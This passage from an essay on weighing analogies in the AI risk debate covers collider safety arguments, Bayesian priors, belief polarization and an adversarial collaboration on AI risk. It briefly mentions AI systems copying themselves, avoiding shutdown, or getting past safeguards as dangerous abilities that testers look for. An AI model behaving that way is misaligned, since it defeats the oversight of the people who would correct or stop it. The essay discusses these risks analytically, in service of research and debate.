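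Ellis and colleagues identify speed as one significant difference between the products of cosmic-ray and LHC collisions. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces flies onward very fast. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so any heavy new particle would tend to be slow.

For some of the feared disasters, this difference in the speed of the collision products is irrelevant. One is based on the speculation that empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, so a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread through the universe. If collisions of this energy could do this, cosmic rays would have started many such bubbles, which would have consumed much of the visible universe billions of years ago.

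The difference matters for microscopic black holes. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC could not make any. In some theories with extra dimensions of space it could, but physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if that expectation were wrong. A stable black hole would have to stay inside the Earth to consume it. One made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through, while one made by the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Giddings and Mangano thought most of the LHC's black holes would escape too, but to be cautious they assumed some would not.

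The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence about black holes that would pass straight through it. In Bartha's terms, the speed difference is a critical disanalogy for this inference.

The physicists responded by splitting the route into two cases. In the first, the black holes have an electric charge, so they would interact strongly with ordinary matter and slow down. Giddings and Mangano estimate that the Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun could stop ones well beyond 100 TeV. Cosmic rays would have left many of them inside the Sun, so its continued existence is good evidence that they are harmless.

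Neutral black holes would interact only through gravity, and neither the Earth nor the Sun would stop the fast ones. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked to neutron stars and white dwarfs, the remnants of dead stars. These are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes, at least in the theories where such black holes could threaten the Earth quickly. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

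The new analogy also had disanalogies. Neutron stars are the densest stars, but their strong magnetic fields drain energy from cosmic rays before the rays reach the surface, so many of the collisions there may be no more energetic than those in the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the controversy, describes neutron stars as "helpful but not definitive". Giddings and Mangano partly solved this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays could hit the companion star and make neutral black holes there, and some of these would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. This argument still required cosmic rays to contain enough light particles such as protons, which was probable but not certain.

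White dwarfs are less dense than neutron stars, so Giddings and Mangano had to choose ones that were heavy enough to stop the black holes, had magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in, and were old enough that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed them. One of the stars they list, WD2159-754, has about 1.17 times the mass of the Sun, a magnetic field that is weak for a white dwarf, and an age of about 2.5 billion years.

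The last part of the argument is about how fast a black hole would grow. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong up to a certain distance, which differs between theories, and normal beyond it. The longer this distance, the faster a tiny black hole can grow. Giddings and Mangano calculated that if it is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to damage the Earth during the Sun's natural lifetime. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges, and those between 15 and 200 ångströms fall into both. Wherever they were uncertain, they made the assumption least favourable to safety, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star.

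Even without the evidence from dense stars, a disaster would have needed several unlikely things to happen together. Gravity would have to be strong enough at these energies for the LHC to make black holes. Hawking radiation would have to fail, while the closely related process by which black holes lose their electric charge would have to keep working. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. They could still have been wrong, and how much that should worry people depends partly on how bad the harm would be.

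A separate disaster scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and both the rays and the surface contain heavy nuclei such as iron. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, an earlier assessment for a collider in New York, used the Moon's survival as evidence that collisions between heavy nuclei don't produce dangerous strangelets.

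Ellis and colleagues explain that this argument needed two assumptions. One was that collisions between iron nuclei are a good guide to collisions between the heavier gold or lead nuclei used in accelerators. The other was that a fast strangelet would not break up in the lunar soil before it could do any harm. Later measurements at the New York collider supported both assumptions. A second argument used cosmic-ray collisions in interstellar space, whose products end up in new stars. If these products included dangerous strangelets, astronomers should have seen stars explode. This argument needs no assumption about speed, though it assumes that strangelets last long enough to get into a star. Since the two arguments depend on different assumptions, someone who doubts one can still rely on the other.

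Physicists can't simply reuse the LHC's safety argument for a more powerful collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a proposed 100 TeV collider, again supposing that black holes don't evaporate. They found that astronomical observations still rule out stable charged black holes. In the theories they thought most worrying, the observations rule out neutral ones only if a quantity called the higher-dimensional Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV. Above that value, even white dwarfs can't be relied on to stop neutral black holes. Sokolov and Pshirkov acknowledge "some loophole", which they thought better data on cosmic rays or dense stars could close.

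### The same rule for both camps

The physicists in the collider debate had to do so much work because they were claiming that a disaster would not happen. Nobody had to assume that people who reassure the public are less honest than people who frighten them. In the AI debate, the same rule will sometimes require more work from optimists and sometimes from pessimists.

One reassuring argument is that alignment can work because people acquire many of their values through upbringing. This is a claim about what is possible. To refute it, a critic has to show that whatever makes upbringing work in people could not exist in AI training. Pointing out that an AI has no body, parents or childhood is not enough. It is therefore relevant whether humans are born with dispositions that make them easier to bring up, as a reader asked Pope and Belrose. If upbringing works only because of those dispositions,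 and nobody can give them to an AI, the analogy doesn't even show that alignment can work. If the dispositions merely help, the analogy still shows that alignment can work, but it gives less reason to think that it will.

A pessimist who claims that no available alignment method will work has to be right about every method. Suppose there are five, and he is 90 per cent sure that each will fail. If the failures are independent, he should be only 59 per cent sure that all five will. He may reply that the methods will fail for the same reason, perhaps because none of them lets developers check a system's actual goals. That reply is legitimate and could raise his confidence to about 90 per cent, but it is a claim about the methods, and he has to argue for it. The analogy with evolution doesn't establish it, because evolution didn't involve any of these methods.

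Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest kind of claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the evolution analogy is one of their arguments for it. A critic who accepts evolution as evidence that training can go wrong, but demands far more evidence that it almost certainly will, isn't applying a double standard.

She should be just as demanding when someone argues that AI is a tool and that tools don't turn on their makers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for the 80,000 Hours podcast, described people who reason that our tools have never gotten out of control. As with cosmic rays, nothing went wrong in a great many past cases. But Cotra's objection to the Google Maps comparison, that people design tools but train AI, also applies here. This difference matters for the same reason speed mattered for black holes, because it might explain why the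 past cases were safe.

It isn't always clear whether someone is claiming that an outcome is possible or that we should expect it. Cotra said that a chimpanzee "could" tear your face off, which expresses only possibility. But Wiblin had asked her for mental models, which a listener might reasonably take as descriptions of what to expect. Barnett's retriever analogy is ambiguous too. In the comments on his post, he says that he isn't claiming AIs will necessarily be aligned by default, only that the question is uncertain. If so, he needs the retriever only to show that a gentle outcome is possible, and a critic who demands that dogs resemble AI in every important respect is asking too much. If he used the retriever to argue that AI will be safe, the same demand would be fair.

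A critic can ask which conclusion the speaker wants people to draw and apply the standard for that conclusion. People often defend an analogy as a mere possibility when challenged, then go back to treating it as a forecast. The critic is then entitled to judge it as a forecast.

A stronger claim mainly justifies requiring more support. It also takes longer to check, because more differences can undermine it, and that is some reason to look harder. But it is no reason to discount the analogy. If the retriever is decent evidence that selection can make an animal gentle, it is still decent evidence of that when an overconfident person uses it to argue that all AI will be safe.

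### Is possibility too cheap to matter?

One objection is that this rule makes claims of possibility much too easy to support. Almost anything is possible, including friendly AI, hostile AI and AI that loses interest in us. If one precedent is enough to support an alarming possibility, while a reassurance has to cover every case, people who fear AI can keep raising new worries indefinitely, and their opponents will have to answer every one.

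This is right about logical possibility, which is easy to establish and shouldn't persuade anyone of much. Claims of the second grade are harder to establish because they require a real case in which the mechanism worked and some reason to think the target could have the same mechanism. Many worries fail this test. For example, no known toaster has developed plans of its own, and toasters have no learning process that could produce them.

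Even a well-supported claim that something can happen doesn't establish very much. It refutes anyone who says the thing can't happen, and it gives people a reason to stop treating the probability as negligible. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, Bartha's doctoral dissertation, discusses how the Bayesian account of science can justify giving a new hypothesis a non-negligible probability before anyone has tested it. Several writers have suggested that analogies could help. The starting probability matters because, on that account, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. But "non-negligible" covers 1 per cent as well as 40 per cent, and a single precedent doesn't settle which is nearer the truth.

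Possibility claims from opposite camps can also both be true. Someone who accepts both evolution and dog breeding as precedents has good reason to reject certainty in either direction. To know what to expect of AI, she also needs to know how often each outcome occurs and which process AI training resembles more. On those questions, both precedents should face equally strict scrutiny.

The objection is also right that an optimist can't be expected to refute an endless list of possibilities one at a time. The physicists relied on a general argument that covered most of the dangers at once, including any that nobody had imagined, and then dealt with the exceptions. An optimist about AI can look for something similar, such as a safeguard that would work whatever goals the system turned out to have. If she finds one, a critic who wants to reopen the question has to explain how an AI would get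 past the safeguard, not just describe another way for it to go wrong.

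## Prior belief as a reason to look harder

Two people can agree about how good an analogy is and still reach different verdicts, because one of them thought the conclusion much less likely to begin with. Statisticians call a person's starting estimate their prior. A low prior is a good reason to spend longer looking for flaws in an analogy, but it doesn't justify giving the analogy less weight.

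### The same weight, different verdicts

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. To take account of some evidence, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

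The chimpanzee analogy uses as evidence the fact that some chimpanzees raised kindly by people later attacked them. Such cases are more likely if good behaviour during an upbringing is generally a poor guide to later behaviour, and if that is true in general, it is more likely to be true of AI. Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio, but suppose it is 3.

A reader who began at 1 per cent now has odds of 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent, and still thinks the conclusion very improbable. A reader who began at 50 per cent now has odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and expects it to be true. Both multiplied their odds by 3, so neither has a double standard, although the first may seem to have brushed the analogy aside.

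To become 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the second reader needs arguments with a combined ratio of 19, and the first needs 1,881. In this sense, the saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence is right. The first reader needs a stronger overall case, but each argument in it counts as much with her as with anyone else.

If she lowers the ratio itself because the conclusion seems improbable, she counts her prior twice, since it is already in the calculation as the starting odds of 1 to 99. The error is easy to miss with one analogy, where cutting the ratio from 3 to 1.5 leaves her at 1.5 per cent instead of 3. But five independent arguments of the same strength would take her from 1 per cent to 71 per cent at the full ratio, and only to 7 per cent if she halved the ratio each time.

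People can make this mistake after getting everything else right. The person who was 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder had good reason to think that a study finding no deterrence was 69 per cent likely to be wrong. That figure is also her revised confidence that the death penalty deters murder. Her prior odds were 9 to 1, and a study that is right 80 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4 against deterrence, which leaves odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. If she then gives the study a ratio of less than 4 because it is probably wrong, she uses her prior a second time.

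### When a surprising claim discredits its source

In one situation, a low prior does justify giving less weight to what somebody says. Suppose a memo claims that nine in ten chimpanzees raised in people's homes eventually maim someone. The official reading it thinks this has only a 1 per cent chance of being true. She doesn't know the writer, and thinks he is equally likely to be careful or careless. If he is careful, he would make the claim only if it were true, but if he is careless, there is an even chance he would make it whether or not it were true.

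The likelihood ratio is 3, so by Bayes' rule she should now be about 3 per cent sure of the claim. She should also be 98 per cent sure that the writer is careless, because a careful writer would almost never make such a claim. A colleague who started out 50 per cent sure of the claim would use the same ratio and end up 75 per cent sure of it, but he would learn nothing about the writer.

The colleague and the official respond differently to the writer's next claim. If it concerns something unrelated that both think is as likely as not, it still has a ratio of 3 for the colleague but only about 1.04 for the official, who now gives almost no weight to anything the writer says. She hasn't counted her prior twice, because what she already knew about chimpanzees was evidence about the writer.

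Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that two people's beliefs can diverge after they see the same evidence, even if their opinions about the hypothesis don't affect how they process it. Different levels of trust in the source can be enough to cause this.

This exception covers only part of an analogical argument. The official can't check facts about chimpanzees from her desk, so she has to rely on the writer for them. But she can judge the step from chimpanzees to AI herself, because the reasoning is on the page and its quality doesn't depend on how careful the writer usually is.

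### Kelly's two ways of rejecting an argument

Thomas Kelly defends the extra effort that people put into arguments they disbelieve, but he rejects discounting those arguments. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly (2008) asks whether people must be unreasonable if they drift further apart after reading mixed evidence, as Lord and colleagues reported that their students did.

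Kelly begins with a way of thinking that is certainly dogmatic, taken from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose I believe that the death penalty deters murder. I might then reason that if it does, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, and since it is sensible to ignore misleading evidence, I may ignore all evidence against my belief. Kelly credits the solution to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Even if my belief was justified at first, new evidence can remove that justification, and then I am no longer entitled to call the evidence misleading.

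Kelly gives another argument that this is unreasonable. Suppose I have no opinion on a question and consult two equally reliable authorities, who disagree. If I dismiss whatever conflicts with the opinion I already hold, I will believe whichever authority I saw first. Kelly thinks the order in which evidence arrives can't affect what it is reasonable to believe.

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't affect the conclusion, because multiplying numbers in a different order gives the same answer. Order does matter if people discount evidence that goes against their current view. Suppose the official starts at 50 per cent, and the chimpanzee memo has a ratio of 3 in favour of danger and the retriever memo a ratio of 3 against. Together they should leave her at 50. But suppose she cuts a ratio from 3 to 2 whenever a memo goes against the way she already leans. She then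 ends at 60 per cent if she reads the chimpanzee memo first and at 40 if she reads the retriever memo first.

Lord and colleagues saw nothing wrong with giving more credence to studies that fit a well-founded belief. They thought the students in their study were at fault only if their original beliefs were stronger than the evidence warranted. Kelly replies that this view is a milder form of the same dogmatism and fails for the same reason.

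He then imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*. Both are sure that people don't have immortal souls, and Socrates gives both an argument that they do. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, and leaves it at that. The second also suspects a flaw, so he goes through the argument much more carefully than he otherwise would and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses.

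Neither Cebes changes his mind, and each would have been persuaded if he had started out neutral. But the second Cebes can say what is wrong with the argument, and his objection would be just as good coming from someone who believed in immortal souls. His prior made him look for a flaw, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw he found. Robert Nozick announced that he was looking for flaws in arguments against free will because he valued the conclusion that we have it, and Kelly likewise says that his motive doesn't matter if the flaws are real.

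Kelly does allow the first Cebes's reasoning in a few cases. Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and his contemporaries were right to conclude that he had gone wrong somewhere, even though they probably didn't have the mathematics to say where. They could see things move, so their own ignorance explained their failure to find a flaw better than the impossibility of motion did. Nobody's belief about the future of AI is nearly as secure as their belief in motion, so someone who can't say what is wrong with an AI analogy should give it the weight it seems to have.

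### Thinking of other explanations

Looking harder can also turn up rival explanations. Suppose one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Somebody who believes in deterrence will probably accept it as the explanation and stop there, while a sceptic will look for another cause. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, the difference is weaker evidence of deterrence for her.

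Kelly thinks she is right to respond this way, because how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on what other explanations one knows about. For example, he says Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer just by offering another explanation of why organisms suit their surroundings, and would have done so to some extent even if there had been no reason to prefer it.

The same thing happens with AI analogies. Soares bases his forecast of a leap in AI on the sudden rise in human abilities. Pope offers a rival explanation of that rise, which is that culture caused it. Someone who doubted the forecast from the start had more reason to look for such an explanation. But once Pope has published it, people who expect the leap have to address it too.

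Two people can know all the same facts and reasonably believe different things, because one has thought of an explanation the other hasn't. Kelly therefore counts the explanations a person knows about as part of their evidence in a broad sense. Once two people have the same evidence in this sense, the order in which they got it doesn't matter. But the order can still affect which explanations they think of, and so what evidence they end up with.

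Kelly says that how long to spend on an argument is a practical question that can depend on whether you have a plane to catch, while how confident to be is usually a question about the evidence. He points out that scientists spend far more effort on results that an accepted theory can't explain than on results it can, and he doesn't think this makes them unreasonable. Infants also stare longer at events they don't expect, and psychologists work out what infants expect partly by timing how long they look.

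But Kelly concedes that if you have looked harder at the arguments against your belief, you will have found more flaws in them and thought of more rival explanations, so the evidence you now have is likely to favour what you already thought. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold from a single source who passes on only the bad things. You aren't unreasonable to think badly of Leopold if you don't know about the filtering, but you would be if you found out and didn't adjust your opinion.

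Kelly concludes that people who know about the effect should be less confident of the beliefs it has probably helped, unless they have a special reason to think they are exempt. He thinks this applies particularly to beliefs formed early and held for a long time. Someone may have much better reasons for a belief now than when she formed it, but she may have them partly because she has believed it all along.

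### What a search is worth

Kelly doesn't say how much less confident people should be, but some arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose a critic expects 80 per cent of the arguments for one side to have a serious flaw, and 20 per cent of those for the other. Suppose also that an hour's search has an even chance of finding a flaw if there is one. She then has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw in an hour spent on an argument from the side she doubts, and a 10 per cent chance on one from the side she favours. If she wants to find as many flaws as she can, she should start with the side she doubts.

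This reason weakens fairly quickly as the search goes on. If an hour's search of a doubted argument finds nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 80 per cent to 67, so a second hour has a 33 per cent chance of finding a flaw. After four fruitless hours, the chance that it is flawed is down to 20 per cent, and a fifth hour is no more likely to find a flaw than the first hour on an argument she agrees with.

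Now suppose there are 100 arguments on each side, and she spends an hour on each argument she doubts and no time on the others. The table shows what she would find on average if her expectations were right, and what she would find if the two sides were equally bad.

| What is true | Side | Flawed arguments | Flaws she finds | Arguments that look sound | Arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
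| Her expectations are right | Doubted | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Her expectations are right | Favoured | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| The sides are equally bad | Doubted | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| The sides are equally bad | Favoured | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If the sides are equally bad, half the arguments on her own side are flawed, but all of them look fine to her. She has found 25 flaws on the other side and none on her own, which seems to confirm what she expected. A very careful critic would notice that she had expected to find 40 flaws there. A better check is to search some of her own side's arguments. Searching 40 of them would turn up about four flaws if her expectations were right, and about ten if the two sides were equally bad.

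Even if her expectations are right, she should treat each argument she hasn't searched for flaws as having a one in five chance of being flawed. She should also raise her estimate that a doubted argument is sound from 20 to 33 per cent if an hour's search finds no flaw. People often look for a flaw in an argument, fail to find one, and remain just as suspicious as before.

A search has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw, which would lower the probability that the argument is sound to zero, and a 60 per cent chance of finding nothing, which would raise it to a third. The average is 20 per cent, where she started, so she can't expect in advance that the search will lower her opinion of the argument. If her opinion of the other side's arguments reliably falls whenever she examines them, she is probably counting the flaws she finds and ignoring the searches that find nothing.

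*Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* uses a similar point against the view that polarization is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. People about to read mixed evidence can predict that they will become more extreme, which someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect of herself.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that this kind of drift can still be rational. A failed search is harder to learn from than a successful one, because when you don't find something, you often can't tell whether it isn't there or you missed it. He argues that each search can be expected to make a person more accurate, even though a long series of them predictably pushes people apart. If he is right, the critic is less to blame, but her list of flaws will still mislead anyone who wants to know which side has the better arguments.

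The number of flaws a search finds is also a poor measure of its value. Suppose the chimpanzee analogy has raised the critic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 3, and a reassuring analogy had earlier cut her odds of catastrophe by a factor of ten. Finding a flaw in the chimpanzee analogy would return her estimate to 1 per cent, while finding one in the reassuring analogy would raise it from 3 per cent to 23. She is a quarter as likely to find a flaw in the reassuring analogy, but it would change her estimate about ten times as much.

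### McWilliams's objection

Kelly thinks that people who don't know about the effect can have reasonable beliefs as long as those beliefs fit the evidence they have, even if a lopsided search produced that evidence. His position is based on evidentialism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's evidence.

McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, accepts Kelly's account of how people come to polarize, but argues that on plausible versions of evidentialism the resulting beliefs are not justified. Part of the dispute is about what McWilliams calls a motivated defeater, which is evidence that a person would have found by thinking further if their motives had been different. Suppose a man could have thought of the obvious objection to the retriever analogy, that people bred dogs for their temperament, in about a minute, but he didn't look for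 objections because he liked the analogy's conclusion. It seems wrong that he should be better justified than someone who did look.

An evidentialist can answer that the man doesn't have the objection, so it isn't part of his evidence, however easily he could have thought of it. Everyone could have found out more about almost everything, and if all of that counted, hardly any belief would be justified. But *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* argues that the man's belief intuitively seems unjustified, that evidentialism in its usual form counts it as justified, and that this gives us some reason to doubt that evidentialism is a complete account of justification.

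McWilliams seems right that something has gone wrong in the man's thinking, whether or not the belief itself is at fault. But for most people who argue about AI, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Kelly excuses only those who don't know that their scrutiny is lopsided. People who have spent years accusing the other side of selective scrutiny know that it happens, so Kelly would tell them to correct for it too.

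### Critics with little time

One of Barnett's readers, who had also defended the comparison with aliens, gave a practical explanation for the selective pushback Barnett had complained about. People have limited time, so if they see two bad arguments, they will usually criticise the one whose conclusion they think is wrong. The reader expected this on every subject, and warned Barnett not to take silence about an argument as agreement with it.

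This is a good explanation of what Barnett noticed. Imagine a forum with 100 readers, 80 of whom expect advanced AI to be dangerous. Somebody posts a bad analogy with domesticated animals, and somebody else posts an equally bad one with aliens. If every reader objects only to bad arguments for conclusions they reject, the first analogy gets 80 objections and the second gets 20. Each reader has used their time sensibly, but a newcomer who counts the objections will think the first analogy is four times as bad as the second.

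Having better things to do is a fair excuse for not checking an analogy that supports your own side, as long as you don't rely on it. If I have never checked the comparison between AI and aliens, I shouldn't use it as evidence.

Critics on opposite sides can also examine every analogy between them, if those who fear AI look for flaws in the reassuring ones and those who don't look for flaws in the alarming ones. But this only works if each side reads what the other finds. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that polarization doesn't require individuals to be irrational, but accepts that the echo chambers it can produce are often bad for the group's reasoning. Barnett's reader agreed that the situation wasn't ideal, and suggested making criticism easier, perhaps with a reaction button for analogies that seem misleading.

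### When the prior is what people disagree about

The discussion so far has taken the critic's prior as given, but in the AI debate, much of the disagreement between the two sides is about the prior itself. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

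The best attempt to find out whether discussion closes such gaps is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts.

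The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
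|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

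Not having studied the arguments is a poor explanation of the sceptics' position in this result. They did more than twice as many hours of work as their opponents, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Some people who worry about AI do think that sceptics just haven't studied the arguments, and the 2025 survey gives them some support, since the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

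Arguments could narrow a gap this large. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent who accepted five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would end up at about 23 per cent. But the two groups also disagreed about the ratios. The worried experts gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. One commenter on the results asked whether the worried experts trusted long arguments on every subject or only on AI. Trusting them only on AI, the commenter thought, would risk special pleading.

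The researchers also asked what lay behind the estimates. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans got there. That second idea is an analogy, so someone who uses a prior based on it to justify extra suspicion of the comparison with retrievers is using one analogy to cast doubt on another.

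The sceptics' starting point has a similar problem, because it depends on which part of the past you look at. Another commenter argued that the burden of proof was on those who expected the future to be different, since nobody has ever built an AI more capable than people, or a technology that could kill everyone. Most years have passed without a catastrophe, but most species of large mammal in the Americas have gone extinct. Both groups agreed that past frequencies are hard to apply to something unprecedented when it isn't clear which past cases to count.

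People often don't change their views much in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Most of the questions in the AI project won't have answers until 2030, but the project grew out of a larger tournament in 2022 that already has some results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters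 had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the experts 8.6 per cent.

This counts against the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI would improve, but the results so far don't show whose prior to trust. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the worried experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw from AI by 2100.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe still varied widely in 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Harford also reports on a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5 per cent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*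 argues that none of these numbers comes from a validated method. If that is right, a critic can still have a prior, but she can't expect anyone else to defer to it.

Her prior belief may also depend on what she happened to hear first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. Among self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and 20 per cent gave a lower one. Soares co-wrote the book, and people who go to such an event may not be typical. Even so, a newcomer who leaves with a higher estimate and then uses it to decide which analogies to scrutinise may end up with quite different beliefs from a friend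 who spent the same evening listening to an optimist.

A critic can still use her own prior, the only one she has, to decide what to read carefully. But she can't expect the other side to accept "I think that's unlikely" as a criticism of their analogy, because they already know she thinks so. If she finds a flaw, she can show it to them, and they can check it without sharing her prior.

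## Unequal costs of being wrong

Two people who agree on the probability of a harm can still need different amounts of evidence before they act, if one of them has more to lose from a particular mistake. The reader who blamed uneven pushback on lack of time also made this kind of argument to Barnett, saying that wrongly expecting an AI catastrophe causes delay, loses a lot of value, and adds a small but significant amount to the risk of human extinction, while wrongly expecting no catastrophe means everyone dies.

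The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions already work this way. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as the worse error, so they let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

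Price was answering a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He objected that the journal had dismissed a possible catastrophe without anything like the certainty this would require, though he didn't claim that the doomsayers were right. Because the harm from wrongly dismissing the concern would be so great, he thinks that those who want to dismiss it should bear the heavier burden of proof, and that anyone who finds this unfair has misunderstood risk management.

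### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting its probability

Philosophers have argued about this since at least 1953, when Richard Rudner claimed that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

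Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people combine these with the costs of being wrong. A scientist can't know every use people will make of a result. One person may plan to give a vaccine to children, and another may plan to give it to cattle. Both can use the same probability that the vaccine is pure, even though they need different standards for accepting that it is.

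Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent accepts the hypothesis that 90 per cent is the right figure, and so still has to decide how sure to be before accepting it. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, since a gambler can take odds of nine to one without first accepting a theory about the odds.

Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, pointing out that scientists make choices long before they have a probability to report, and that the consequences of error matter to those choices too. One of her examples is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which different pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as a tumour will raise more false alarms and miss fewer real dangers. Such choices affect the final probability, usually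 without the knowledge of the people who receive it.

Douglas also argued that values can help a scientist decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but can't take the place of evidence. Because failing to detect a poison would be terrible, a pathologist may reasonably count doubtful spots as tumours, but he may not count a clearly healthy patch of liver as one.

Judging an analogy involves similar borderline cases. Suppose the official with the two memos can't tell whether the difference between bringing up a chimpanzee and training an AI is critical. If she must mark the analogy as sound or unsound, she has to choose which mistake to risk, and that depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. But she can avoid most of the problem by recording a likelihood ratio of about 3 and noting that it might be anywhere from 1.5 to 6. Then Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well, and nobody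 has to weigh the consequences of a mistake until somebody has to decide what to do.

### The threshold for taking precautions

Suppose the official has to decide whether to delay the release of an AI system for a year. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which is a delay that turns out to be needless. Let L be the cost of a false reassurance, which is how much worse off everyone is if she allows a harmful release than if she had delayed it. If the probability of harm is p, the average costs of the two mistakes are:

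cost of delaying when there was no danger = (1 − p) × C

cost of going ahead when there was danger = p × L

She should delay if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the threshold:

delay if p > C / (C + L)

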